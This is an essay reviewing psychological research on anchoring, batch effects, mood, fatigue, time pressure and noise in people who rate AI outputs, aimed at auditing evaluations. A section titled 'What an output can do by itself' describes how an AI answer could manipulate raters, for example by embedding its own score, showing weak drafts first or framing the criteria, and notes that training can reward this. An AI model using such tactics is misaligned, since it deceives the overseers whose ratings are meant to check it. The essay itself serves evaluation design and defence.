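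Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested anchoring on lawyers in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). In one experiment, junior lawyers read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time, then rolled dice to set the prosecutor's demand. The dice were loaded to give either three or nine months on probation. The lawyers said whether the demand was too low, too high or about right, and then chose a sentence. Although 79% called the demand irrelevant to their decision, those who rolled nine gave an average of eight months and those who rolled three gave five, according to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In another experiment, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience were also influenced by a demand they had been told was random.

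The same paper supports selective retrieval, because incriminating arguments came to mind more easily after a high demand than after a low one. Later evidence is less favourable. Harris and colleagues (2019) reported failures to replicate a key result of the theory. The results of *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered preprint with 1,968 participants, fitted insufficient adjustment better than selective retrieval. They also fitted the idea that anchors influence people more when their own estimates are noisy.

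If anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too soon, giving them less time should leave their estimates closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect in four studies with 898 participants, so a developer can't assume that giving raters more time will reduce anchoring. The metastudy also found little or no benefit from incentives or from a page break between the anchor and the estimate, so showing a suggested score on an earlier screen may not help either.

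### Which versions hold up?

Anchoring effects in Klein and colleagues' large replication project were two to three times as large as in the original studies, according to *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021). *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports an average difference of 0.825 standard deviations between estimates made after high and low anchors. At that size, the average person shown a high anchor gives a higher estimate than about 80% of people shown a low one. The effect remained large after corrections for publication bias.

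However, individual results varied widely around that average. The meta-analysis found weaker or no effects for random numbers, for numbers people just happened to see, and for numbers about something else, such as a length shown before a price. Two large studies also failed to replicate anchoring by numbers shown too briefly to notice. A page number beside an answer is therefore much less likely to distort a rating than a suggested score on the rater's own scale.

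Anchoring also depends on the task. Imhoff and Nickolaus note that it can disappear when people aren't asked to compare the anchor with the right answer. By that reasoning, asking raters "Is 6 too high or too low?" could influence them more than showing them a 6. In Röseler and colleagues' studies, anchoring vanished when participants answered on a visual scale or chose between two options. This is a modest reason to try sliders or forced choices with raters, though a forced choice between two AI answers has the problems of side-by-side evaluation.

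Screening out susceptible raters looks less promising. Röseler, Weber and colleagues reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, after analysing more than 50,000 anchored estimates. A rater's measured susceptibility would therefore be a poor guide to how they would respond to the next anchor.

### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

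Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) called valuations "coherent arbitrariness" when they are consistent with each other but depend on an arbitrary starting point. They had business students write the last two digits of their social security number as a price, say whether they would pay that price for each of several products, and then name the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered about \$56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about \$16. Yet almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, whatever their number. In other experiments, people asked for more money to listen to an unpleasant sound for longer, but an arbitrary first price affected how much they asked for overall.

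Replications have been mixed. Bergman and colleagues (2010) found anchoring in a similar experiment with products, though it was weaker among participants who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only weak effects on how people valued ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated an experiment with unpleasant sounds and found a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. A random number can apparently shift valuations sometimes, but probably by less than it shifted the keyboard prices.

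Even a weaker effect would be hard to detect by checking a rater's scores against each other. Suppose one rater scores three answers 4, 5 and 6, and another, who started from a higher number, scores them 6, 7 and 8. Both rank the answers in the same order with the same gaps, so neither looks inconsistent. But a developer who approves any answer scoring at least 6 would approve one answer using the first rater's scores and all three using the second's.

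The shift does no harm if the developer only compares scores from the same rater, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences unchanged. An arbitrary starting point matters when the developer sets a fixed pass mark or combines scores from raters with different starting points.

### The same answer in a weak batch and a strong one

The other items in a batch can also affect a score. Allen Parducci's range-frequency model, a psychological theory from the 1960s, says that people judge an item partly by its position between the worst and best items and partly by its rank. For item $i$ with merit $x_i$ in a batch of $N$ items, ranked from 1 for the worst to $N$ for the best, the judgment is

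$$J_i = w\,\frac{x_i - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} + (1-w)\,\frac{\text{rank}_i - 1}{N-1}$$

The first fraction is the range value and the second is the frequency value. Both run from 0 to 1, and $w$ is the weight on the range value. On a scale from 1 to 7, the score is $1 + 6J_i$.

Suppose an AI answer has a merit of 60 out of 100, and a rater gives range and frequency equal weight. The table shows the rater's score for that answer in three invented batches.

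| Merits in the batch | Range value | Frequency value | Score for the answer with merit 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 60, 70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 5.65 |
| 50, 60, 80, 90, 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2.35 |
| 20, 60, 65, 68, 70 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 4.15 |

The answer loses 3.3 points when it moves from the weak batch to the strong one. A better answer can also score lower than a worse one rated in another batch. The answer with a merit of 80 gets 4.3 in the strong batch, while the answer with a merit of 60 gets 5.65 in the weak batch. A developer who tested two systems months apart, each with its own batch, could conclude that the worse system was better.

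The third batch has the same worst and best items as the first, but the answer still loses 1.5 points because more of the other items are better. This suggests a limit to the common precaution of showing every rater the same examples of a terrible answer and an excellent one. The examples may stabilise the range, but the mix of answers in between can still affect the score.

Parducci's evidence came largely from simple judgments, such as the sizes of squares, but he also applied the idea to moral judgment. In a 1968 article, he reported that students judged the same misdeeds more leniently when the rest of the list was worse. Similarly, someone rating AI answers may find a moderately harmful one acceptable after a morning of reading extremely harmful ones. A developer can measure this effect by putting the same answer in several batches that differ in how harmful the other answers are.

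A rater whose score changes hasn't necessarily been fooled. Someone who gives the answer a 6 in the weak batch and a 2 in the strong one may have the same opinion of it both times and be grading on a curve. The scale is at fault if the instructions didn't specify whether a 6 means "good" or "good for this batch".

### When a machine suggests the mark

Some developers have an AI model score an output first and then ask a person to check the score. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, studied a similar arrangement with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise had either four correct answers and deserved 8, or one correct answer and deserved 2. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested mark to a colleague or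 an AI grader, and the teachers then gave their own marks.

When the suggested mark was too low, teachers' marks missed the correct one by an average of 1.38 points if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 if it was labelled as an AI grader's. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the gap was 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average error under the colleague label. Without the adjustment, it was about 14%. When the suggestion was too high, the average errors were 1.93 points under the colleague label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

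Every teacher saw a 5, so the experiment measures the effect of the AI label, not the effect of the suggested mark. A teacher who left the mark unchanged would have been 3 points off. The average errors are consistent with a strong pull towards 5, but some teachers may have had other reasons for their marks, such as reluctance to give a student 2 out of 10.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers let the harsh AI marks stand because they saw the AI as competent and responsible. This explanation is less well supported than the main result, because teachers answered the questions about competence only after grading, and in both versions they rated human graders as more able than algorithms on average.

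The results point to the danger that an automated grader undervalues good answers and the people checking it leave too many of its marks unchanged. They point less clearly to the danger of an AI system that wants its own work approved, because such a system would suggest a mark that was too high, and teachers here deferred no more to the AI than to a colleague.

Following a suggested score can also be sensible. Imhoff and Nickolaus make this point about judges who move towards a prosecutor's demand, since the demand may contain useful information. But a developer who shows raters a machine score no longer gets an independent human score. Suppose a rater would have given an answer 8, sees a machine score of 5, gives it 40% of the weight, and settles on 6.8. If the developer then averages the human and machine scores, the result is 5.9, and the machine score has 70% of the weight instead of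 half.

Raters given a second suggested score may still not judge independently. Imhoff and Nickolaus had 475 law students sentence a defendant for manslaughter after reading demands from the prosecution and the defence. Both demands influenced the sentences, and their order made no difference. The results were best explained by each demand influencing different people. If raters behave the same way, a high suggestion and a low one could leave the average score about right while making individual raters' scores differ more.

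The simplest precaution is to collect the human score before showing the rater the system's assessment. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a researcher's blog post, cites a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. The post also warns that scoring unaided is hard when answers are long and the criteria are complex. It suggests instead that experts identify the facts a good answer needs and a model then search the outputs for them.

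### Question wording and changing standards

The wording of a question can also lead raters to favour one output. Schoch, Yang and Ji raised this problem in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* (2020). They sampled 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 that used human evaluation, only 8 reported the wording of their questions, so readers of the other 43 could not tell whether it had influenced the results.

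Schoch and colleagues report no experiment on wording, but their hypothetical examples are plausible. "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" presupposes that A is more fluent, whereas "How do sentence A and sentence B compare in terms of fluency?" does not. Instructions can also favour a system if their examples of good writing happen to resemble its outputs. Schoch and colleagues cite a 2012 study of a related problem by Dell and others. Participants who knew which of two systems the interviewer had developed tended to say they preferred that one, even when it was worse.

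More recent work suggests that even a carefully worded question may not keep raters to a fixed standard. Shankar and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" for the way people revise their criteria as they grade. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them all down in advance. The study was small and qualitative, so it can show that drift happens but not how common it is.

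Raters' standards often drift because they are learning. A rater might notice only on the twentieth medical answer that none of them mentions the maximum dose, and then start marking answers down for leaving it out. The new standard is better, but the first 19 scores are now too generous. A new criterion can also change which answer ranks highest, whereas the batch effect in Parducci's model leaves the order of items within a batch unchanged. Rescoring the early answers under the final criteria would make the scores comparable. But if the rater has instead started to expect a decorative table because several answers had one, rescoring would apply that mistake to the early answers too.

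### What an output can do by itself

An output can include its own anchor, for example "I would give this plan 9 out of 10". It can imitate a weak batch by showing two poor drafts before the recommended one. It can also influence the rater's criteria by opening with a list of what a good answer should contain, chosen to match its own strengths. An output doesn't normally determine the question, the scale, the other items in the batch, or the label on a suggested score. The AI system that produced it gains control over some of these only if the developer also uses that system to grade outputs or write the rating instructions.

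If the developer assigns outputs to batches at random, every system's outputs are equally likely to benefit from a weak batch, so no system gains by learning to exploit this. But if adding "9 out of 10" to an answer raises its score, training on those scores will reward the system for adding it.

A stated confidence such as "I am 95% sure" is harder to classify because it is part of the claim. An auditor could show the same answer with "95%" to some raters and "60%" to others, but raters who trust the first version more may be responding sensibly. Whether their trust is justified depends on how often the system's "95%" answers are correct, which the auditor can check on questions with known answers. If only 60% of them are correct, the stated confidence is raising approval more than the system's accuracy justifies.

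## Do mood, fatigue and time pressure change evaluators' verdicts?

An AI system can write "9 out of 10" under its own answer, but it usually can't choose whether a rater reads that answer first thing in the morning or at the end of a long shift. Varying the rater's state helps detect exploited judgment only if incidental moods, tiredness and hurry affect verdicts and exploits benefit from this. A state is incidental when its cause has nothing to do with the output under review.

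Since the 1980s, psychologists have reported striking effects of moods and other states unrelated to the judgment being made, but larger studies have confirmed few of them. The evidence is strongest for time pressure, mixed for mood and fatigue, and weakest for disgust. There is little direct evidence about people who rate AI outputs. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stress shared by many raters could bias preference labels, and they propose a plan for testing this.

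### Sunny days and life satisfaction

The best-known work on mood is Schwarz and Clore's (1983) *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In their first experiment, 61 undergraduates described a happy or a sad event from their own lives in detail, then rated their satisfaction with life as a whole. Those who described a happy event reported more satisfaction. The experimenters told some students that the small, dark, soundproofed room they were in had made earlier participants feel tense and depressed. Students who described a sad event but could blame the room for their bad mood did not rate their lives lower.

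In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days and asked about their life satisfaction. People reported higher satisfaction on sunny days, but only if the interviewer had not mentioned the weather first. Each group had about 14 people, because the experiment combined two kinds of day with three ways of handling the subject of weather.

Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, explain the results by saying that people judge something partly by unconsciously asking themselves how they feel about it, and may mistake an existing mood for a reaction to it. On this account, people rely on their feelings unless something makes them doubt that the feelings are relevant. A gloomy rater might therefore take the gloom as a sign that an answer is poor, and a developer could prevent this by first asking about the rater's day. In both experiments, however,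 drawing attention to the cause of a mood changed only the effect of bad moods.

Later studies have not found a weather effect close to the original size. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, reports a gap of 1.7 points on a 10-point scale in the 1983 study. That is about one standard deviation, twice the average framing effect that McDonald and colleagues found for moral judgments, and slightly more than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who had married in the past year and people who had lost a spouse. In 90,000 observations from an Australian household survey, the effect of weather was basically zero. Lucas and Lawless (2013), in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, studied over a million Americans and found that most daily weather conditions were unrelated to life satisfaction.

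A defender of the 1983 study could argue that it used unusual days, including the first sun after a long grey spell, whereas the surveys covered ordinary ones. Simonsohn replies that the difference came from low satisfaction on the rainy days, which fell several days into a wet period and so resembled the days before them. In the American data, the effect was also no larger on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

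A more recent result suggests that the effect may be small rather than absent. *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that matched interviews with nearly 30,000 people in China to local weather records. People reported slightly higher life satisfaction on sunnier days. Sunshine after the interview did not predict their answers, which makes it less likely that an unrelated trend explains the result.

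None of these surveys measured mood, so they can't refute the theory behind the 1983 study, as Simonsohn accepts. Yap and colleagues (2017) tested the theory more directly with nine replications of earlier mood experiments, with 118 to 401 participants each and 2,046 in total. Most found no significant effect of mood on reported life satisfaction or happiness, and the significant effects were much smaller than the original ones.

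### Moods can push verdicts either way

Some evidence suggests that mood affects judgments about things other than one's own life. *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect* reports three studies, with 202, 1,065 and 524 participants, in which people's judgments tended to match their mood at the time. A person in a good mood would, for example, think good weather more likely. But the researchers did not assign these moods. People with cheerful temperaments may be both happier and more optimistic, in which case the results would be little evidence of how an unusually bad day affects a rater.

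Moods can also push judgments in the opposite direction. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which participants sat in either a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the unpleasant room gave their lives overall lower ratings but were more satisfied with their housing, presumably because it compared well with the room. In another experiment, people found funny film clips funnier after watching a film that put them in a bad mood.

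The effect of mood also depends on what the evaluator is asked. If a happy person has to rate how well a story succeeds in being sad, the good mood can lower the score. Schwarz and Clore think the reader still takes the mood as a sign that the story is pleasant, which counts against a sad story. Similarly, a cheerful rater might score a joke too high, and score a warning about a dangerous drug too low because it doesn't seem serious enough.

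Averaging over many outputs could hide such effects completely, because increases in acceptance for some outputs would cancel decreases for others. The large effect of weather has so far failed to replicate, and the evidence for a smaller, less predictable effect of mood is mixed.

### Disgust and moral judgment

Disgust seemed a promising way to show that feelings drive moral judgment, because a bad smell can cause it without anyone having done anything wrong. In the first published experiment of this kind, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust when they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". Participants rated misdeeds as more immoral when the description contained their word. Schnall and colleagues (2008) then reported that people judged more harshly when they smelled a novelty "fart spray", and that a filthy desk or a disgusting film clip had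 the same effect on some participants.

*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 published and unpublished tests of whether disgust from an unrelated source makes moral judgments harsher. On average, it made them harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, equivalent to shifting an evenly split choice by about 5 percentage points. The average was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. Smaller published studies also tended to find larger effects, which suggests publication bias. Trim-and-fill, a method that corrects for such bias by adding estimates of missing studies, added ten studies to the published set and lowered its average from 0.17 to −0.01.

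As with the framing studies, trim-and-fill may have overcorrected. But Landy and Goodwin regard even 0.11 as an upper bound, because many of the experiments had other flaws that could have inflated the result. A failure to produce disgust can't explain why participants judged other people's behaviour only slightly more harshly. Most of the studies checked that participants, or people in a pilot test, found the smell, picture or film disgusting, and they did.

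Disgust had seemed to affect moral judgment most when it came from tastes and smells. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water, and then had them judge six acts, such as shoplifting and a man eating his dead dog. Those who had the bitter drink judged the acts more harshly by over a standard deviation. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies. The pooled effects were smaller than the original ones, and every 95% interval included zero. If disgust were responsible, people should have judged more harshly after the bitter drink than after either of the others. In one analysis, they judged more harshly than after water, but not more harshly than after punch.

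*Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* also found substantial statistical support for no effect, in experiments with 87 and 510 participants. The main contrary result is from *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), which pooled 101 studies and found an average effect of 0.40. However, it included only published, peer-reviewed work, and 49 of the studies were correlational. It also found that moral attitudes were more strongly related to how easily a person is disgusted than to whether they were disgusted at the time. Easily disgusted raters could therefore be consistently stricter than others, but this doesn't show that a rater's verdicts change with a passing feeling.

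*What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?*, a 2025 primer, describes the wider relationship between disgust and morality as unsettled. The largest tests did not support the narrower claim that unrelated disgust makes verdicts noticeably harsher. This is mildly reassuring for developers whose raters switch between disgusting material and ordinary answers, though reading such material for months may affect people in ways that one bitter drink in an experiment does not.

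### The parole boards

The most famous evidence on fatigue comes from Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), who examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Two meal breaks divided each working day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour was about 65% at the start of a session, fell to nearly zero by the end, and returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions wore the judges down, so they chose the easier option of leaving things as they were.

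This explanation holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) learned from people who worked in the system that the order was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In the paper's figures, prisoners with a lawyer succeeded in 35% of cases, compared with 15% for those without.

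Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. The two success rates also suggest that representation can't fully explain it. Even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and every late one did not, the success rate would drop by about 20 percentage points, not 65. But given the boards' habits, early and late cases could still differ in ways the researchers had not measured.

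Glöckner (2016) identified another problem, which arises even if the cases wait in random order. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and unfavourable ones about five. If each ruling took exactly that long, and a judge with six minutes left before lunch started only a case that would fit, that case would always end in a refusal, even if the judge was not tired. A real judge could only guess how long a case would take, but Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce much of the apparent decline. He concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect of fatigue or hunger, but he did not rule out an effect.

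Developers could easily make the same mistake with records of AI ratings. If raters can skip items or leave long answers for the next day, the answers they judge late in a shift will differ from those they judge early. A fall in approval over the shift would then be weak evidence of tiredness unless the developer had randomly assigned both the answers and their order.

### Does self-control run out?

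The parole study drew on a theory called ego depletion, which holds that acts of self-control use up a limited resource. Baumeister and colleagues (1998) asked hungry students to eat radishes and leave a plate of freshly baked chocolate biscuits alone. These students then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for students allowed to eat the chocolate. A 2010 meta-analysis of 198 tests put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations.

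Preregistered tests, in which researchers fix the method and analysis beforehand, produced far smaller effects. Hagger and colleagues (2016) ran the same experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants and found an effect of 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Critics objected that the first task was not tiring enough. Vohs and colleagues (2021) used two procedures in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants and found an effect of 0.06.

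The ego depletion effect has largely failed to replicate in the laboratory, at least with the methods researchers usually use to produce it. But those tasks lasted only minutes, and it is reasonable to believe, even without the theory, that a person reads less carefully after six hours of grading or a night without sleep.

### Doctors, nurses and graders

Field studies have produced conflicting results. Linder and colleagues (2014) studied 21,867 visits to clinicians for respiratory infections. The odds of an antibiotic prescription were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first. Tired clinicians may find it easier to prescribe an antibiotic than to explain why it won't help. But patients who come at different times may also differ in how ill they are or how firmly they ask for drugs.

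Andersson and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem by studying nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line. Callers reached whichever nurse was available, so rested and tired nurses dealt with similar cases. The researchers found no evidence that nurses' judgments changed in the way decision fatigue predicts, and their analysis favoured there being no effect. This is better evidence than the parole data, although the nurses followed a set protocol that may have kept their judgments steady.

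Grading is more like the work of AI raters. Wang, Pei and Li analysed over 30 million grading records from the University of Michigan, where the grading software listed students alphabetically by default. Students with surnames late in the alphabet received grades about 0.6 points out of 100 lower than students with early surnames. The pattern reversed for graders who worked from Z to A, so differences between the students can't explain it.

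Fatigue could explain this result, or graders may become stricter as they see the same mistake again, much like the raters in Shankar and colleagues' study who changed their criteria as they went. Either way, a difference of 0.6 points would seldom change whether someone approves an answer. The evidence from these studies that ordinary fatigue changes professional verdicts is mixed, and the better-controlled studies find little or no effect.

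### Time pressure

Psychologists have found in many kinds of task that people generally make more mistakes when they have to answer faster. For the test, it matters more whether hurry makes people rely on irrelevant features. Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2017) tested this by having participants choose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble, described as either gains or losses. The wording influenced participants more when they had to decide quickly.

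This suggests that an auditor who varies one thing at a time could miss the most important effect of hurry. Suppose that 60% of unhurried raters accept an argument in its original wording and 55% accept it in a neutral rewording, while 70% of hurried raters accept the original and 45% accept the rewording. If half the raters in each group see each wording, average acceptance is 57.5% in both groups, so hurry appears to make no difference even though it raises the effect of wording from 5 percentage points to 25.

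Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) found a pattern even closer to the one the test predicts. They asked people to judge the accuracy of true and false news headlines under a deadline while doing a memory task, then let them reconsider without either. Thinking longer lowered belief in the false headlines but not in the true ones. However, a headline takes only a few seconds to read, so the result may not carry over to a long argument that a rater has to work through.

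Experiments on AI advice have had less consistent results. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. The advice improved performance overall, but in 7% of cases it led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not significantly change how often this happened, though it seemed to make the errors worse. Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles with several kinds of AI help and found that time pressure changed how they used it. The effect depended on the kind of help and on whether the person tended to rely too much on AI in general.

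There is strong evidence that time pressure reduces accuracy, and good evidence that it strengthens some framing effects. It doesn't strengthen every irrelevant influence, since Röseler and colleagues found no link between how much time people had and how strongly an anchor influenced them. It is still unclear whether time pressure makes people accept more bad AI advice.

### A pass under a weak state means little

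If sad films hardly ever change verdicts, then raters still accepting an argument after watching one is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because they would still accept most exploits too. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 approved outputs were exploits. If the film led raters to reject 6% of those and 5% of the sound outputs, the probability that a still-accepted output was an exploit would fall only from 20% to 19.8%. An auditor who listed stability under sadness, disgust and mild tiredness as three separate successes would greatly overstate how well the argument had been tested.

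A small audit would also struggle to detect effects of the size found in this research. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two equal groups, an auditor needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

raters in each group. For an effect of 0.5, that is 64. For the 0.11 that Landy and Goodwin found before correcting for publication bias, it is about 1,300, and for the 0.06 in the larger ego depletion study it is over 4,400. With 100 raters in each group, an auditor would detect an effect of 0.11 only about one time in eight. An audit that finds no effect of mood may therefore have been too small to find one, and even a successful detection would fall well within a tolerance of 10 points.

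This is a reason to spend an audit's budget on time pressure before mood or disgust, and to check that the chosen state affects raters at all. One way to check is to include some flawed arguments that rested raters usually reject. If hurried raters reject them just as often, the time limit was probably too generous to show whether time pressure changes other verdicts.

### When a tired rater rejects a good proof

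An evaluator's state can change verdicts even when nothing is exploiting their judgment. Following a proof takes concentration, and a rater who loses track of the argument may reject a sound proof.

Consider a proof with 20 steps and a rater who accepts it only after following every one. If a rested rater has a 99% chance of following each step and a tired rater has a 95% chance, independently of the other steps, the chances of acceptance are

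$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

This sound proof loses 46 percentage points when the evaluator is tired. A sound three-step proof would lose only 11, so the test would penalise the longer proof for being demanding.

Fatigue can also raise acceptance, as with a short, fluent argument that contains one false step. If rested raters notice the mistake 70% of the time and tired raters 30%, and raters accept the argument unless they notice, acceptance rises from 30% among rested raters to 70% among tired ones. The long proof and the flawed argument have similar sensitivities, 46 points and 40, because $\Delta$ ignores the direction of the change, so an auditor should record the direction. The original proposal makes most sense as the claim that when raters get some rest, an exploit that relied on inattention should lose support, while a demanding proof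 should gain it.

Even the direction in which fatigue shifts verdicts is only a clue, because it depends on what raters do when they can't follow something. Tired judges refused parole more often in Danziger and colleagues' account, whereas tired clinicians in Linder and colleagues' study prescribed antibiotics more often. A rater who rejects whatever is confusing will reject many long arguments when tired, whether sound or flawed, so both kinds would gain support after a rest. A rater who accepts whatever looks competent may approve a long proof without checking it, whether tired or rested. Some exploits, such as a subtle change in a word's meaning, work only on readers alert enough to have followed the argument that far.

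An auditor can test whether tired raters tend to accept or reject proofs they can't follow by giving tired and rested raters a mix of proofs already known to be sound or flawed. If tired raters reject what they can't follow, their preference labels will train a reward model to score demanding arguments low, and that model will then reward an AI system for leaving out steps that a careful reader would need.

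## How can a rater's random variation be told apart from an exploitable bias?

Raters also change their verdicts when nothing about the answer, the question or their own condition has visibly changed. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, for example, one rater gave the same reply to a greeting three very different scores. If an auditor rewords an answer and a third of raters change their verdicts, the auditor can't yet attribute all those changes to the rewording, because some of the raters would have changed their verdicts anyway.

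Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, divide error into two parts. Bias is the average error across many judgments, and noise is the spread (standard deviation) of the errors around that average. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors, equals the sum of their squares:

$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Suppose an AI answer deserves 60 out of 100, and a large pool of raters gives it 72 on average with a standard deviation of 9. The bias is 12, the noise is 9, and the mean squared error is 144 + 81 = 225.

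The noise itself has three sources, whose squares also add up:

$$\text{noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{stable pattern noise}^2 + \text{occasion noise}^2$$

Level noise arises because some raters are stricter overall than others. Stable pattern noise comes from lasting differences in how raters respond to particular answers, as when two equally strict raters always disagree about answers that contain a joke. Occasion noise is the variation in one rater's verdicts on the same answer at different times. In the example, the three kinds of noise could be 7, 4 and 4 points, since 49 + 16 + 16 = 81.

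Averaging the scores of nine randomly chosen raters shrinks all three components of noise and cuts the squared noise from 81 to 9. Averaging nine scores from one rater shrinks only the occasion noise, so the squared noise falls to about 67. Neither method reduces the 144 that comes from bias.

An AI system doesn't need to know who will read its answer to exploit a bias that most raters share. It can exploit stable pattern noise only if it knows something about the rater, for example that this user likes flattery. Occasion noise is much harder to exploit because the system usually can't predict it.

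Without an answer key, nobody knows that the answer deserves 60, so nobody can measure the bias directly. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to looking at the back of a shooting target, where the scatter of the holes is visible but the bullseye isn't. An auditor can still measure how much more one version biases raters than another, provided both have the same merit $T$. Their average scores are then $T + b_1$ and $T + b_2$, and subtracting one from the other leaves $b_1 - b_2$.

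### The identical repeat

The auditor shows some raters the same item twice to find out how many verdicts would have changed without any change to the item. In an invented example, 200 raters judge an answer, do other work, and then judge the same answer again. Another 200 judge that answer first and then a version with added flattery.

| | No to yes | Yes to no | Total changes | Net shift towards yes |
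|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer both times | 20 | 20 | 20% | 0 points |
| Flattery added the second time | 50 | 20 | 35% | 15 points |

In the first group, a fifth of the raters changed their verdicts, but the changes cancelled out. An auditor who saw only the second group and counted every change would conclude that flattery had changed 35% of the verdicts.

McNemar's test checks whether changes lean in one direction by more than chance would explain. It ignores the raters who gave the same verdict twice. If flattery made no difference, the 70 changes in the second group should split about evenly, and the test measures how far they depart from that:

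$$\chi^2 = \frac{(50-20)^2}{50+20} \approx 12.9$$

Chance would produce a value this large about three times in 10,000. The 95% interval for the net shift runs from about 7 to 23 points. The statistic is zero in the first group.

McNemar's test doesn't use the first group, but the auditor still needs that group because reading anything a second time might make raters more favourable, or more bored. If 35 raters in the first group had moved to yes and 20 to no, repetition alone would have produced a shift of 7.5 points, and only the other 7.5 would be due to flattery.

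The total number of changed verdicts also matters, because a net shift of zero can hide two opposite effects. If 50 raters moved to yes and 50 to no after the flattery, half the raters would have changed their verdicts, compared with a fifth under identical repetition. The most likely explanation would be that flattery wins over some people and puts off others. A system that could tell the two groups apart could exploit the difference.

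Raters who remember their first verdict may repeat it to look consistent, which would make occasion noise seem smaller than it is. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between the two readings of the same item.

The sensitivity measure $\Delta$ takes the largest difference across many conditions, which can be large even when the conditions are identical copies. Suppose ten groups of 100 raters all read the same version of an argument that 80% of people accept. Sampling error alone will make the highest and lowest acceptance rates differ by about 12 points on average, so the argument would usually fail a test with a tolerance of 10 points.

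### Luck doesn't recur, but a bias does

Suppose a developer collects one score for each of 20 answers that all deserve 60, and the scores have a standard deviation of 9. The highest score will average about 77. If new raters score the top answer, their scores will average 60, because it came first by luck. Now suppose half the answers contain flattery that adds 6 points for every rater. The top answer will usually be a flattering one, and new raters will still overrate it by 6 points on average.

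*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives a real example of selection on luck. Its researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. But a developer who tested both copies privately and published only the higher score could rank above those four models without improving anything. The paper found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

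Training has a similar asymmetry. If each preference label flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$, a preference that raters would express with probability $p$ appears in the data with probability

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

Unbiased raters choose each of two equally good answers 50% of the time, and flipping labels at random doesn't change that share. If raters choose the longer of two answers 73% of the time and a fifth of the labels flip, the share falls to about 64%, and the reward model's bonus for length falls from 1 to about 0.57. Random flips shrink the differences between answers, but they can't create a difference or reverse its direction while the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half. A bias towards length can create a difference between equally good answers, and collecting more labels from the same raters only helps the reward model learn that bias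 more precisely.

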